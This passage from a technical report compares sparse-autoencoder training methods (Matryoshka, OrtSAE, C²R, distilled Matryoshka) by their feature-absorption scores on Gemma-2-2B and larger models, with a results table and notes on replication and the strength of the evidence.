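In the main version, the core also doesn't count towards the limit on active latents. An "animal" latent in the core can then fire on elephants without taking a place from another latent, which removes the TopK pressure to absorb it. Exempting the core also raises the total L0 above the target, so the paper includes a second version that applies the limit to the core as well, and reports the same general pattern.

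### The scores side by side

The clearest comparison comes from Jin and colleagues, who trained batch TopK, Matryoshka, OrtSAE and C²R SAEs under the same conditions, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents, $K = 100$ and five random seeds per method. Every row in the table uses that layer, and lower absorption scores are better.

| Method | L0 | Absorption, baseline | Absorption, method | Cost |
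|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka, original test | 40 | 0.49 | 0.05 | Variance explained falls from 72% to 70%; training takes 50% longer |
| Matryoshka, retrained | 100 | 0.191 | 0.036 ± 0.007 | KL divergence about 6% higher |
| OrtSAE, retrained | 100 | 0.191 | 0.082 ± 0.020 | KL divergence about 2% higher; 4.6% of latents never fire in a separate check |
| C²R | 100 | 0.191 | 0.066 ± 0.019 | KL divergence about 2% lower; 0.9% of latents never fire in a separate check |
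| Distilled Matryoshka | Targets of 20–640 | Ordinary Matryoshka, shown only in a graph | Lower in the graph | Several extra training runs; worse interpretability at the lowest targets |

The baselines in the first four rows are batch TopK SAEs, and the ± figures are 95 per cent confidence intervals. The KL figures are this report's conversion of a score that compares the damage each SAE does to the model's predictions with the damage from zeroing the layer. The first row isn't directly comparable with the next three, because its SAEs have a lower L0 and were trained on different text.

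Matryoshka clearly has the least absorption in Jin and colleagues' five-seed comparison, although they say C²R does best. Elsewhere they limit the claim to methods that preserve reconstruction, which is more accurate. The intervals for C²R and OrtSAE overlap considerably, and in a separate single run the two scored 0.059 and 0.061, so the evidence that C²R reduces absorption more than OrtSAE is weak. Both clearly improve on batch TopK.

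They also ran single tests on larger models, at layer 20 with $K = 100$. On Llama-3-8B, absorption was 0.147 for batch TopK, 0.098 for OrtSAE, 0.041 for C²R and 0.035 for Matryoshka. On Qwen3-8B, absorption was only 0.007 for batch TopK, so there was almost none to reduce.

Matryoshka training doesn't consistently reduce accuracy either. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAE preserved the model's predictions better than the batch TopK one. It also scored highest on removing misleading correlations (0.117, compared with 0.105 for C²R and 0.035 for batch TopK) and on targeted probe perturbation (0.037, compared with 0.023 for C²R and 0.005 for batch TopK). The hedging that its early prefixes encourage evidently doesn't outweigh its advantages on these tests.

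The original Matryoshka test and the comparison by Jin and colleagues both use autoencoders matched for sparsity and dictionary size. Distilled Matryoshka meets this condition only in the version that applies the limit to the core.

The Matryoshka result has the strongest replication. Jin and colleagues, who were not involved in the original work, reproduced it using public training code from one of the original researchers. They also retrained OrtSAE, and their results give independent support that it reduces absorption. The scores for C²R and distilled Matryoshka come only from the researchers who proposed them.
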